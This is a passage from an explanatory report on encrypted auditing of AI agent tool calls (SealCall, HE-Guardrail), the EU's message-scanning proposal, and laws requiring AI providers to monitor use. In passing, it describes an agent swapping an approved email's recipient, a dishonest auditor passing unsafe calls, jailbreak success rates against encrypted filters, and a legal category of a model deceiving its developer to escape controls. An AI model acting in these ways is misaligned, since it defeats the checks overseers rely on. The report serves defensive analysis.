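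4. **Compare it with unsafe calls.** The auditor's server stores *K* encrypted vectors, *p*₁ to *p*ₖ, each made from a known unsafe call. It computes the dot product of *z* with each of them, which means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results. A higher dot product means the calls are more alike.
5. **Decrypt and decide.** The controller decrypts the *K* similarities and takes the highest, *s* = max(*z* · *p*ⱼ). It blocks the call if *s* ≥ *τ*, where *τ* is a threshold set in advance. Finding a maximum is awkward in CKKS, so the controller does this after decryption.
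6. **Bind the decision to the call.** Before asking for the audit, the controller saves the exact call and notes the expected state of the system. It releases the saved call only if the decision belongs to that request and nothing has changed since.

Without the last step, an agent could get approval for an email to the customer and then send it to someone else. SealCall keeps the call blocked if the answer is late, repeated or damaged, whereas Copilot Studio by default lets the agent proceed if its auditor is slow. The binding code passed all 36 of the team's tests, which covered replayed answers, altered calls and outdated states.

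### A calculation with three numbers

Suppose vectors had only three numbers and the auditor had two unsafe examples, *p*₁ = (0.8, 0.6, 0) and *p*₂ = (0, 0.6, 0.8). The agent proposes an email containing internal prices, which the controller turns into *z* = (0.6, 0.8, 0). The similarities are

- *z* · *p*₁ = 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 + 0 × 0 = 0.96
- *z* · *p*₂ = 0.6 × 0 + 0.8 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.48

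The higher score, 0.96, exceeds the threshold of 0.9, so the controller blocks the email. A harmless calendar entry with the vector (0.6, 0, 0.8) would score 0.48 and 0.64, so the controller would allow it.

CKKS might return 0.960001 instead of 0.96, but the email would still be well over the threshold. Luo and colleagues prove that encryption can't change the decision if no similarity is off by more than *ε* and the true score is further than *ε* from the threshold. In the tests, SealCall's final scores were off by at most 0.0000015.

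### How often SealCall was right

Luo and colleagues tested SealCall on 1,252 tool calls from two public collections of agent tasks, AgentHarm and AgentDojo. In the original data, 717 of the calls were labeled safe and 535 unsafe. The team kept all calls from the same task together when splitting the data, so SealCall was never tested on a task it had trained on.

The main measure was F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of blocked calls that were unsafe, and recall is the share of unsafe calls that the system blocked.

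F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

SealCall's mean F1 was 0.840, where 1 is perfect, and it wrongly blocked 11.2% of the safe calls. Going by those figures, it missed roughly 90 of the 535 unsafe calls and blocked about 80 safe ones. At that rate, someone whose agent made 50 safe calls a day would have five or six of them blocked.

The team also tried a stricter threshold, chosen to block at most 10% of safe calls in a separate calibration set, but it blocked 15.3% of them in the test. A company that adopted such a system would have to calibrate it on its own agents' work and keep checking the calibration.

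Simpler methods did better on the same inputs. The times and response sizes in this table come from one representative model of each kind.

| Method | F1 | Safe calls blocked | Time per encrypted score | Size of response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SealCall, comparison with unsafe examples | 0.840 | 11.2% | 0.176 s | 0.131 MB |
| Comparison with the average unsafe example | 0.818 | 12.0% | 0.016 s | 0.235 MB |
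| Logistic regression | 0.913 | 8.9% | 0.043 s | 0.235 MB |
| Support vector machine | 0.905 | 5.2% | 15.267 s | 0.131 MB |

Logistic regression multiplies each number in the input by a learned weight and adds up the results, which suits CKKS very well. It was more accurate than SealCall's own method and about four times as fast. SealCall's comparison does let the user look up which unsafe example a blocked call resembled, but for most users that probably isn't worth the extra mistakes.

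StepGuard-4B, a specialised language model that read the plaintext, scored 0.882 on 416 of the calls, compared with 0.837 for SealCall. StepGuard-4B may have seen some of these public tasks in training, so the gap is only a rough estimate of how much performance an auditor loses by not reading the text.

At the stricter threshold, the full SealCall system scored 0.812, lower than the 0.846 scored by a classifier based on the tool's name. Some tools in these collections must appear mostly in unsafe calls, so a system can score well with little understanding of the context. Removing the embedding reduced SealCall's score to 0.769, a difference that could be due to chance. Removing the facts about tools and inputs reduced it to 0.718.

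### When only the permission changes

Luo and colleagues then tested whether SealCall could identify what a user had authorised. They wrote 80 scenarios, each with a safe and an unsafe version. The two versions had the same proposed call and history and differed only in the user's permission, for instance in who could receive a file or for what purpose. They worded each version in two ways, giving four cases per scenario.

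SealCall didn't get all four cases right in any of the 80 scenarios, whereas tossing a coin for each case would get all four right in about five. Within a single wording, SealCall judged both the safe and the unsafe version correctly in about one scenario, compared with 20 expected from coin tosses. It did worse than chance because it nearly always gave both versions the same answer, while random guesses would differ half the time.

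None of the other classifiers in this test, including logistic regression, got a complete scenario right either. A small program written for the test's fixed sentence patterns solved every one, so the necessary information was in the text. The scenarios are artificial and use only two basic sentence patterns, but the quotation email that Luo and colleagues use to explain why auditing needs context depends on the same kind of distinction. To catch that email reliably, an auditor must connect "public version only" to the source of the prices.

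SealCall performed much better when rewording didn't change the meaning. For 100 calls with two rewordings of the task each, its F1 stayed between 0.785 and 0.791. The vector seems to capture the general subject of a task and the type of action, but to lose the conditions attached to it. Encryption protects the vector's contents but can't restore information the controller left out.

A stronger embedding model might preserve those conditions, but it would have to run on the controller. Moving more of the evaluation there leaves less reason to hire an outside auditor.

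### What the encrypted audit costs

Encrypted scoring took little time and data at this scale. With 256 numbers per vector and 16 unsafe examples, one scoring took 0.176 seconds on a single thread of an ordinary Intel processor. Each query was 0.331 megabytes. Packing the similarities together reduced the answer from 3.761 megabytes to 0.131. The encrypted examples took up 5.302 megabytes, but the controller or the provider has to prepare them only once.

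Preparation and scoring together averaged 0.663 seconds. Most of that time went to creating the embedding, which took 0.485 seconds and involved no encryption. One query in 20 took 1.16 seconds or more. These times exclude network delay. For comparison, Copilot Studio gives its outside auditors one second to answer.

The encrypted decision matched the unencrypted one in all 760 records. These records represent 380 queries, each tested with two ways of arranging the encrypted response. The queries cover four scoring methods, with 251 for SealCall's own method. This is still convincing evidence that the encryption works as intended.

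The measurements also raise the question of whether the controller needs to send anything out at all. Once it has prepared the vector, it could compare the vector with the unsafe examples itself in 19 microseconds. It would need the examples in readable form, but 16 vectors of 256 numbers make a very small file. SealCall doesn't keep the examples secret from the controller anyway, because the controller can work them out from the similarities it receives.

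An auditor willing to share its examples could therefore let customers download them, and no text would leave the user's side in any form. The encrypted service makes more sense for an auditor with a large, valuable collection that it updates constantly. Luo and colleagues note that protecting such a collection from the customer would require a different protocol that reveals only the final result.

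Specialists normally learn from attacks on their customers, and the secrecy also removes this benefit of hiring one. SealCall's auditor can't see the calls it scores or find out which ones the controller blocked, so it would have to learn about new attacks elsewhere, perhaps from customers who report them.

### An auditor that cheats, and an auditor that waits

SealCall assumes a semi-honest auditor, as BlindBox does with its middlebox. A dishonest auditor still couldn't read the email, but it could return a properly encrypted false score and let an unsafe call through, and the controller couldn't detect this. SealCall has no proof that the server did the right computation, but Luo and colleagues suggest adding one.

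An honest auditor can still see when and how often the agent proposes an action. If the auditor's company also runs the agent's email service, it may be able to match the encrypted queries to real messages.

The auditor could also store encrypted vectors and try to decrypt them years later. CKKS relies on the difficulty of Ring-LWE, a mathematical problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that attacks some versions of this problem. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement from a group of cryptographers, attacking current US encryption standards with the algorithm would take vastly more computation than older attacks, which were already far from practical.

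That is reassuring, but it doesn't settle whether homomorphic encryption is safe from the attack. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that the attack has an advantage only when a parameter called the degree is extremely large. The US standards use degrees from 256 to 1,024, while SealCall uses 8,192. Neither Ryan nor CIRG estimates the resources the attack would need at that size. Customers whose secrets will matter for decades should probably wait for such an estimate. Short-lived information, such as a price quotation, is less of a concern because it will be out of date long before anyone builds a suitable quantum computer.

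### Homomorphic encryption in everyday use

Apple uses homomorphic encryption in Enhanced Visual Search, which lets people find photos by typing the name of a landmark. Millions of people may therefore already use homomorphic encryption without knowing it. The steps are close to SealCall's. The phone picks out the part of a photo that may show a landmark, turns it into an embedding and encrypts it. Apple's server compares the encrypted embedding with an index of known places and returns encrypted scores, which the phone decrypts. Apple's *About Enhanced Visual Search in Photos* stresses that the phone sends the encrypted embedding, not the photo.

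Comparing each photo with every landmark in the world would take too long, so the phone tells the server which part of the index to search. That choice could hint at what the photo shows. To hide the choice, the phone mixes in fake queries, and another company's relay conceals the phone's internet address. SealCall avoids this leak by comparing every call with every example. This is easy with 16 examples but would be much slower with thousands.

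Kaur, Cachet and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Text Inference for Health-Misinformation Classification and Semantic Retrieval*, measured the time and data transfer needed to compare one encrypted query with 7,128 stored texts. Their first version took 222 seconds and transferred 6.11 gigabytes. A version that handled many comparisons at once took 5.2 seconds and transferred 2.13 megabytes. Without encryption, the same search took 0.057 seconds.

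Kaur and colleagues' main system checks health claims, which people may want to keep private because their questions can reveal symptoms or treatments. The user's device turns a claim into 1,324 numbers and encrypts them with CKKS. The server applies logistic regression to the encrypted numbers, and the device decrypts the resulting score and uses it to determine whether to flag the claim as misleading.

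The system classified 97.1% of 1,081 test claims correctly, and encrypting the data did not change the results. Labeling every claim true would have been right 83% of the time. Each check took about 0.12 seconds. Along with the SealCall results, this suggests that simple classifiers on encrypted text are now fast enough for ordinary use, at least for questions as general as whether a claim resembles known misinformation.

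### Protecting a user and policing one

SealCall protects a user who wants the audit. The user's side holds the key, reads the score and releases the call, so a user who wanted to do something forbidden could alter the controller to ignore the score, and the auditor would never find out. Kaur and colleagues' system has the same property, but this hardly matters when a user has asked whether a health claim is true.

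An organisation can still police its members with such a system if it runs the controller. The law firm in the earlier example could put the controller on its own server and route all its agents' emails through it. A lawyer then couldn't override a block, and the outside auditor couldn't read the client's memo. But the firm's administrators could read it, so the encryption would give the lawyer no privacy from the firm.

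Apple's web filter for children works in a similar way. When a parent restricts adult sites, the child's phone encrypts each web address and sends it to Apple's server, which looks it up without decrypting it. The phone decrypts the answer and blocks the page if the site is restricted. The encryption hides the child's browsing from Apple, but the blocking depends on the parent controlling the phone's settings.

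*HE-Guardrail* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for a user whom nobody else controls. The AI provider runs its model entirely on encrypted prompts, so it can't tell whether the user is asking for something harmful, and only the user can decrypt the answer.

In HE-Guardrail, the provider's server runs a safety filter on the encrypted prompt, or on the model's encrypted internal state, as well as the model itself. The filter's verdict, *g*, is also encrypted. It is close to 1 for a safe request and close to 0 for a harmful one. The server combines it with the model's answer *Y* and a standard refusal *R*:

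response = *g* × *Y* + (1 − *g*) × *R*

The user decrypts the answer if *g* is 1 and the refusal if *g* is 0. The server also adds random noise to blocked responses to hide any faint trace of the original answer. The provider enforces the rule without learning what the user asked or whether the filter blocked it. This works because the user wants an answer that only the provider's model can produce. SealCall's auditor has nothing comparable to withhold, since the agent's tools are on the user's side.

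The encrypted filters made the same decision as their plaintext versions for 99.7% of prompts. But the filters were weak. Min and colleagues tested them on six families of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Without a filter, an average of 11.0% succeeded. The best filter, Llama Guard, reduced this to 7.1%, and the other two barely changed it. Against attacks spread over several messages, Llama Guard reduced the success rate only from 16.3% to 16.2%. It also refused 33 of 1,805 harmless requests.

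The filters added no delay, because the encrypted model took longer to write its answer than any filter took to check the prompt. But they needed far more hardware. Llama Guard used about 140 extra gigabytes of graphics memory when run separately. Running it together with the model avoided this but halved the number of requests the system could handle at once.

| System | What the server does with encrypted data | Who acts on the result | Can it stop an unwilling user? |
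|---|---|---|---|
| SealCall | Compares a tool call with unsafe examples | The user's controller | Only if someone else runs the controller |
| Health claim checker | Scores a claim | The user's device | No |
| Apple's web filter | Looks up a web address | The child's phone | Yes, while the parent controls the settings |
| HE-Guardrail | Runs the AI model and a safety filter | The provider's server | Yes, when the filter recognises the request as harmful |

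A provider that uses HE-Guardrail learns even less than OpenAI does from Private Safety Processing, because it gets no alert when the filter blocks a request. It can't suspend an account after repeated attempts, so a user can keep trying new wordings.

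## Mandatory message scanning: the European Union's proposal

In the cases so far, a company, developer or user chose to have traffic inspected, but a government can also make inspection compulsory. In 2022 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed forcing online services to scan users' private messages for child sexual abuse. The proposal, which critics call "Chat Control", covers messages between people, not AI traffic, but few plans for compulsory inspection have had such a thorough public debate.

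As of 5 December 2026, EU law doesn't require any service to scan private messages. Services may scan them until 3 April 2028, but only if the messages aren't end-to-end encrypted. Negotiators are still arguing about the permanent rules and plan to meet again on 8 December.

### Where the scanning happens and what it looks for

In an ordinary chat or webmail service, TLS encrypts a message on its way to the provider's server, which decrypts it. With end-to-end encryption, the sender's device encrypts the message so that only the recipient's device can decrypt it, and the provider delivers the message without being able to read it.

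Server-side scanning checks the plaintext on the provider's server, so it doesn't work on end-to-end encrypted messages. Client-side scanning checks the content on the user's device, before encryption or after decryption. Like a browser extension, the scanner can read the message even though the encryption stays intact.

The easiest material to find is an image that somebody has already identified as abuse. Child protection organisations keep databases of hashes, which are short codes computed from verified images. Nobody can turn a hash back into the image. The scanner computes the hash of each picture and looks it up in a database. Many scanners use perceptual hashes, which stay similar when someone resizes or slightly edits a picture. These catch more copies, but unrelated pictures occasionally match.

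New images aren't in any database, so a classifier (an AI model that sorts content into categories) has to estimate whether a picture shows abuse, which may depend on whether someone is 17 or 19. Grooming, in which an adult approaches a child online to abuse them, is harder to detect because the software has to assess a conversation.

### How the proposal changed

Some companies had voluntarily scanned messages for years before a change in EU telecoms law in December 2020 extended strict confidentiality rules to messaging and webmail. The change left this scanning without a legal basis until August 2021, when a temporary regulation exempted it from those rules.

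The Commission proposed permanent rules on 11 May 2022. Under its proposal, a court or an independent authority could order a service to search for known and new images of child sexual abuse, and for grooming. These detection orders could also cover end-to-end encrypted services. Because an encrypted service's servers can't read messages, the service would probably have needed client-side scanning to comply.

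The European Parliament and the Council must both agree on the law. The directly elected Parliament settled its position in November 2023, accepting detection orders only as a last resort, for a limited time and with a judge's approval. The Council, which represents the national governments, needed two more years. It dropped mandatory detection because governments couldn't agree on it, according to Agence Europe's *Danish Presidency of EU Council gets green light to move forward*. CADE's *Council agrees on negotiating position for EU rules* reports that the Council wanted to make voluntary scanning permanent instead. Pingen (2025) explains in *CSAM Regulation* that under the Council's position, platforms would still have to assess the risk of abuse on their services, and authorities could order them to remove or block illegal content.

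The Parliament, which worries more about privacy, is now the institution insisting on compulsory searches, because it wants them to replace voluntary scanning of everyone.

| | Commission, 2022 | Council, late 2026 | Parliament, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides to search private messages | A court or independent authority | The provider | A judge |
| Whose messages | Potentially every user of the service | Potentially every user of the service | Specific users |
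| What for | Known images, new images and grooming | At least nine governments want all three, and others want less | Known images |
| End-to-end encrypted messages | Included | No duty to decrypt, but voluntary scanning in dispute | Excluded |

### The law in December 2026

The temporary regulation expired on 3 April 2026. The Commission had asked for two more years, but Parliament rejected the extension by 311 votes to 228 (European Parliament, *Extension of the temporary derogation from the ePrivacy Directive*, 2026). On 4 April, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snapchat announced that they would keep scanning anyway (Agence Europe, *Four internet giants will continue to voluntarily detect child sexual abuse material*).

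The Council then revived the plan, a step that its presidency had described as unprecedented after a rejection by Parliament. The result was the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026), a new regulation adopted in July. It permits scanning but doesn't require it, and it sets several conditions:

- Providers may not scan audio, or messages to which end-to-end encryption "is, has been or will be applied". The words "will be" appear to rule out client-side scanning before encryption.
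- Software that scans text may look for patterns that suggest abuse but must not be able to work out what the conversation is about.
- A person must confirm a suspected new image or case of grooming before the provider reports it. Matches with known images don't need this check.
- Providers may keep suspicious content for at most 12 months and must publish their error rates every year.

The permanent rules are less settled. A June progress note from the Council presidency, *Regulation laying down rules to prevent and combat child sexual abuse* (Council of the EU, 2026), recorded provisional agreement that providers would not have to decrypt messages or create access to them. Negotiators had not agreed on who may search private messages. *Chat Control 2* (Alexandersson, 2026) reports that they again failed to agree on 29 September, when the presidency had no mandate from governments to accept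 Parliament's targeted orders for private messages.

In late November, *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026) reported that the Council was apparently considering bypassing Parliament's negotiators. The treatment of encryption has also become uncertain. On 1 December, *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) still described encrypted content as provisionally excluded. But *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) reports that Ireland, which holds the Council presidency, had proposed removing the explicit protection for encryption from the rules on voluntary scanning, according to a document leaked that day. The German Bar Association warns that this could permit client-side scanning. National ambassadors met on 2 December, ahead of the negotiations on 8 December. If those negotiations fail, the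 July regulation stays in force until April 2028.

### The case for scanning

The strongest reason for scanning is the scale of the abuse. According to Commission figures in EUbusiness' *Agreement on EU rules to combat child sexual abuse*, reports of online child sexual abuse rose from one million in 2010 to more than 23 million in 2025. The 2025 reports included 61.8 million files, mostly images (29.4 million) and videos (26.3 million). Some of the increase must come from better detection. The figures also don't count victims, since one widely shared video can produce many reports, but they still describe an enormous amount of material.

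Police depend on these reports because the people in a conversation often can't or won't complain. Two abusers who exchange images have no reason to report each other, and a child may be too young or too frightened. According to a paper from the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, a considerable share of successful investigations is based on reports from NCMEC, the US organisation that collects them from technology companies. Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations into online child sexual abuse* reports that the head of Europol, the EU's police agency, expressed grave concern when the temporary regulation was about to expire.

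End-to-end encryption can cause a similar loss. Once a service introduces it, the servers can no longer check the messages, so server-side scanning stops producing reports. The provider can still act on user complaints and on information such as who contacts whom, but neither is likely to detect a known image shared between two willing participants, as scanning could.

Supporters also point out that matching known images doesn't require anyone to look at innocent pictures. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British child protection organisation, describes the method as effective, already in use and privacy-preserving. The voluntary system leaves gaps, though. Reuter writes that the services scanning under it are Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo, and the Commission argues that legal uncertainty keeps others from scanning widely.

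### The objections and the replies

In *Bugs in our Pockets* (2021), Abelson, Anderson and twelve other security researchers set out the best-known technical case against client-side scanning. They argued that it amounts to bulk interception spread across everyone's devices. Unlike a wiretap, which normally targets a suspect, client-side scanning searches the devices of people whom nobody suspects.

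Abelson and colleagues object that users can't verify what the software searches for, because the list consists of hashes. A supporter could argue that a search revealing only illegal images doesn't reduce anyone else's privacy, but users can't confirm that the search is so limited. Someone who controls the list could add a political leaflet, and the software would search for it in the same way. The July regulation legally limits scanning to detecting child sexual abuse. That limit is a real safeguard in a country with independent courts, but a later government could change the law, and the scanner would already be installed on every phone. BlindBox has the same weakness, since the rule author decides what it searches for.

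Abelson and colleagues also doubt that the method would catch determined criminals. An offender can study the software on their own phone and alter pictures until they no longer match. An attacker could also make a harmless picture that matches and send it to someone to get them into trouble. Researchers made such false matches in 2021 for a system that Apple had planned for iPhones, and Apple later abandoned the plan. However, companies that openly scan messages still find plenty of abuse, which suggests that many offenders are careless or don't know about the scanning.

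In a joint opinion adopted on 28 July 2022, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor warned that detection orders could in practice lead to general and indiscriminate scanning of almost everyone's communications. They considered the tools for detecting new images and grooming too intrusive and too prone to error, and recommended removing grooming detection from the proposal.

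The Commission replied that it had built in limits. Each order would expire and would need approval from an independent body, which could give it only after finding a significant risk on the service. These limits restrict when scanning can begin, but an order could still require a messaging service to scan the messages of millions of people who had done nothing suspicious. Parliament's targeted orders would largely avoid this problem, but they would miss offenders whom the police don't yet suspect, and finding them is one of the main purposes of scanning.

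Making the scanning voluntary hasn't ended the dispute. The German Bar Association argues that mass surveillance without suspicion remains unlawful even when a company chooses to do it. *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (Breyer, 2026) reports that nearly 600 scientists have signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning. Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament, campaigns against the proposal. France presents the removal of encrypted messages from the scanning rules as a concession to Parliament and refuses to also give up grooming detection.

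### How many reports are useful

Germany's federal police, the BKA, received 205,728 reports from the American organisation NCMEC in 2024, of which 106,353 (51.7%) described something criminally relevant under German law, according to BMI, BKA and UBSKM's *Bundeslagebild Sexualdelikte gegen Kinder und Jugendliche 2024* (2025). The other 99,375 reports did not, but someone's pictures or messages may still have passed through a company, NCMEC and the German police.

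These figures don't measure the error rate of message scanning, because reports can also come from users or concern public posts, and some may describe material that is illegal in the United States but not in Germany. Relevant reports don't always lead to a suspect. According to heise's *Sexual abuse*, the head of the BKA said the agency had forwarded cases to state authorities about 16,000 times. One case may combine several reports, so the police didn't necessarily ignore the other 90,000 reports. He also said the number of reports overwhelmed his staff, so useless ones can delay work on those that could help a child.

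There are no equally good figures for the whole EU. The European Commission evaluated voluntary scanning in *Implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/1232* (2025). In *Chat control evaluation report*, Breyer quotes the Commission's admission that "available data are insufficient" to judge whether the scanning is proportionate, and he takes this as a reason to stop scanning. Supporters can fairly reply that missing data don't show that scanning fails. But after four years of scanning under the temporary rules, the companies and governments that wanted to continue should have had better evidence.

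### The arithmetic of rare events

Even an accurate detector makes many mistakes when it looks for something rare. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a service scans one million conversations, of which 100 are concerning. If its detector finds 99% of the concerning conversations and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, it will flag 99 concerning conversations and 9,999 harmless ones.

- Correct flags: 100 × 0.99 = 99
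- Wrong flags: 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999

Of the 10,098 flagged conversations, fewer than one in 100 is concerning, although the detector is right about 99% of all conversations.

The service could greatly reduce wrong flags by using a more accurate detector or searching fewer people. If matching known images produced only one false alarm per million harmless conversations, the service would get about one wrong flag for its 99 correct ones. This is why many people who would accept image matching oppose classifiers for new images and text. If a judge instead limited the search to 1,000 conversations, including all 100 concerning ones, the original detector would produce only nine wrong flags.

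A wrong flag reduces privacy mainly because somebody usually has to read the conversation to discover the mistake. The July regulation requires this human review for new images and grooming, which protects innocent people from false reports to the police. In the illustration, it would also mean that strangers read 9,999 harmless conversations.

Messages flagged by mistake would probably be sensitive, because a detector's errors tend to resemble what it looks for. They might include a parent's photo of a child in the bath, two teenagers' private pictures, or an abuse survivor's conversation with a counsellor. A lawyer defending someone accused of abuse could also have messages about the evidence flagged. The regulation leaves national rules on professional secrecy in place, but a reviewer may not know that a message is privileged until they have read it.

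If the reviewer makes a mistake too, the conversation goes to the authorities. Under the permanent rules provisionally agreed in June, the user might not learn about a report for six months. The rules would also create an EU Centre to filter reports before the police receive them, and it could not forward or keep manifestly unfounded ones. This would limit the damage, but the centre would already have had access to the conversation.

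### Whether AI chatbots are covered

The July regulation probably doesn't cover a conversation between one person and a chatbot. It applies to interpersonal communications services, such as messaging and webmail, which EU law defines as services for exchanging information between people. For the same reason, the confidentiality rules that made the exemption necessary for messaging probably don't apply to chatbot prompts. The EU's general data protection law does apply, so an AI provider that wants to scan prompts would have to justify the scanning under that law.

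The permanent regulation might reach further, because it also covers hosting services, which store content for their users. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise texts on detection* (2026) proposed allowing providers to search content that isn't public, and the June note makes clear that this would include hosting services. A chatbot that saves uploaded pictures and past conversations could arguably count as a hosting service. The provisional agreement on the regulation's scope doesn't settle whether it does, so a court or a regulator might have to decide.

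AI traffic can also pass through services that the rules clearly cover. If someone copies a chatbot's answer into an unencrypted message to a friend, the messaging provider may scan it like any other message. A webmail provider may likewise scan an email that an AI agent sends to a customer through its service.

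## Laws that require AI providers to monitor use

The EU drafted its scanning rules for messages between people, but other laws apply directly to AI companies. Some require a company to keep records, others to detect when a user is suicidal or to report accidents to a government. None of the main laws passed so far appears to require an outsider to read users' conversations routinely. A bill before the US Senate would let parents read everything their young children write to a chatbot.

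For most adults, the larger risk is that a provider will store conversations to meet a legal duty or to defend itself in court, and then leak them or be ordered to hand them over.

### Five separate duties

A law can require an AI provider to do any of five things:

- keep logs, which are records of how people used the system;
- detect certain content, such as a user's talk of suicide;
- report incidents, such as a death or the theft of a model, to a government;
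- alert someone, for example a parent or the police, about a particular user;
- give an outsider access to its systems or records.

These requirements affect privacy differently. Software can check a message for signs of suicide and store nothing. A company can report the theft of a model without mentioning any user. A log may hold whole conversations, or only times and version numbers. But an alert about a user must identify that person to be useful, and whoever receives it will usually want to know what the person wrote.

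A US statute requires providers to report child sexual abuse material that they learn of on their services, but it explicitly doesn't require them to search for it.

Many new chatbot bills combine several duties. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 such bills in 37 US states this year. It compares the advancing bills across 19 kinds of provision, including independent audits, harm detection and limits on sharing data.

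### Logs under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts its strictest duties on high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess credit. Article 12 requires these systems to record events automatically. The provider and any organisation that uses the system must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. A general chatbot isn't normally high-risk, but a company that uses one to rank job applicants may be running a high-risk system.

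The Act lists minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from features such as their faces, and those logs must include the input that led to a match. It doesn't require other systems' logs to contain prompts and outputs, so their providers could perhaps record only the time, the software version and the decision. But the logs are supposed to help people trace what went wrong, and a log without text is not much use when a rejected applicant complains. Many companies will probably keep the text to be safe.

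Article 72 also requires post-market monitoring, which means collecting and analysing data on how a system performs in use. Error rates, complaints and tests could provide much of this data. Under Article 21, an authority that gives reasons can also demand a high-risk system's logs. The Act therefore gives an outsider access, but only case by case, and the authority must keep what it receives confidential.

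Most of the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk AI systems were originally due to start in August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring. A separate duty, in force since August 2025, requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to document serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office.

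### Recognising a user in danger

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which people use for social or emotional relationships. Its central rule, according to a California Assembly committee analysis, is that an operator may not offer such a chatbot without a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. If a user expresses suicidal thoughts, the chatbot must refer them to a crisis service, such as a hotline.

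To do this, the operator has to detect the message, but it can use a classifier on its own servers, and only the user receives the notice. From July 2027, operators must also tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many of these notices they sent, without any personal details. Nobody outside the company has to read a conversation. The operator may still store a record that a particular person was suicidal, which would be very sensitive if it leaked.

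New York has had a similar law on companion chatbots since November 2025. Its governor signed another in October 2026, according to *New York governor signs AI chatbot child safety law* (Holt, 2026). This is probably the bill covered in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. That bill left the state attorney general to decide how companies must verify users' ages. Age checks could tie a real identity to a previously anonymous account, though they don't reveal conversations.

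A law can also lead companies to scan for content without requiring it. New Jersey's A5090, a bill in committee since May, would fine AI platforms $20,000 each time they failed to prevent certain harmful conduct, but would excuse companies that had made reasonable efforts (Giella, 2026, *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*). A company that wanted to prove its efforts would have good reason to scan conversations and keep the results.

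### Accidents, audits and inspections

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is aimed at developers of the most capable models. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The term covers four situations:

- somebody steals or tampers with a model, and a person dies or is injured;
- harm results from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage;
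- the developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured;
- a model deceives its developer to escape controls, outside a test, in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely.

In the report, the developer must give the date of the incident, describe it briefly, explain why it qualifies, and state whether it involved the company's internal use of the model. The developer can do all of this without including a user's conversation. If someone is in imminent danger, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

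New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers only 72 hours to file a report. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the law applies to large developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

Governments want these reports because the developer may be the only one who knows that something went wrong. The duty to report gives a company a reason to monitor use, since it can't report an incident it never noticed. However, the company can do the monitoring itself and choose its own method.

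Illinois went further with SB 315, signed in July 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The law takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits begin in 2028. An auditor can presumably check whether a developer follows its safety policies mostly from documents, interviews and test results. But to check whether the developer's misuse detectors work, the auditor might ask for a sample of flagged conversations.

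A proposal in the North Carolina General Assembly would license certain chatbots and let state employees inspect them, including their source code, their storage practices and how they collect, use and retain data. The officials could also test how a chatbot responds in various scenarios. These tests would tell them a lot about the product without showing them any real user's chats, so the loss of privacy would depend on whether inspectors only examined the storage system or also read the chats stored in it.

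### New Jersey's chatbot bill

New Jersey's bill A5607 would cover almost every chatbot, including those for customer service and office work. Its sponsors introduced it on 5 October 2026. Giella reports that a committee approved it two weeks later by five votes to one, with one abstention. By mid-November it was before the Assembly Appropriations Committee. Both chambers and the governor would still have to approve it.

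Most of the bill's data rules protect users from the provider. According to the official statement, reproduced in *Assembly Committee Passes Chatbot User Protection Bill* (Pizarro, 2026), the bill would forbid providers from selling chat logs, restrict the use of logs for advertising, and generally limit storage to two years. Users could download their own logs at any time. Providers would also have to assess their chatbots every month for risks of harm to users.

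The bill doesn't explicitly require anyone to read conversations for the monthly assessment. It leaves the rules on reducing risk to the attorney general, and the model bill it is based on would also have the attorney general choose the metrics. A provider could meet a rule about how often its chatbot gives dangerous medical advice by running a few thousand test questions, but a rule about how many users show signs of emotional dependence would be hard to meet without analysing real chats.

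*People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026), a model bill written for three advocacy groups, bans using chats to classify someone's personality or behaviour beyond what the user's request needs. But its definition of this profiling excludes processing "for purposes of user safety", so a provider could still run a classifier to detect suicidal or violent users.

The model would let providers keep logs for ten years, while the New Jersey version limits them to two. The model also gives users access to logs that the provider "has retained", while the New Jersey statement requires providers to retain a user's logs in a usable format and make them available at any time. Someone could read that as a duty to keep the logs in the first place, which would be odd for a privacy bill and a problem for services that promise to store nothing, though the legislature could fix this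 with a small change in wording.

The bill's liability rule may matter more than its data rules. A provider would be responsible for injuries from its chatbot even if it had taken all reasonable care. This would give it a strong incentive to detect users at risk before they come to harm, and to keep conversations as evidence in case one of them sues.

### Parents' access under the CHATBOT Act

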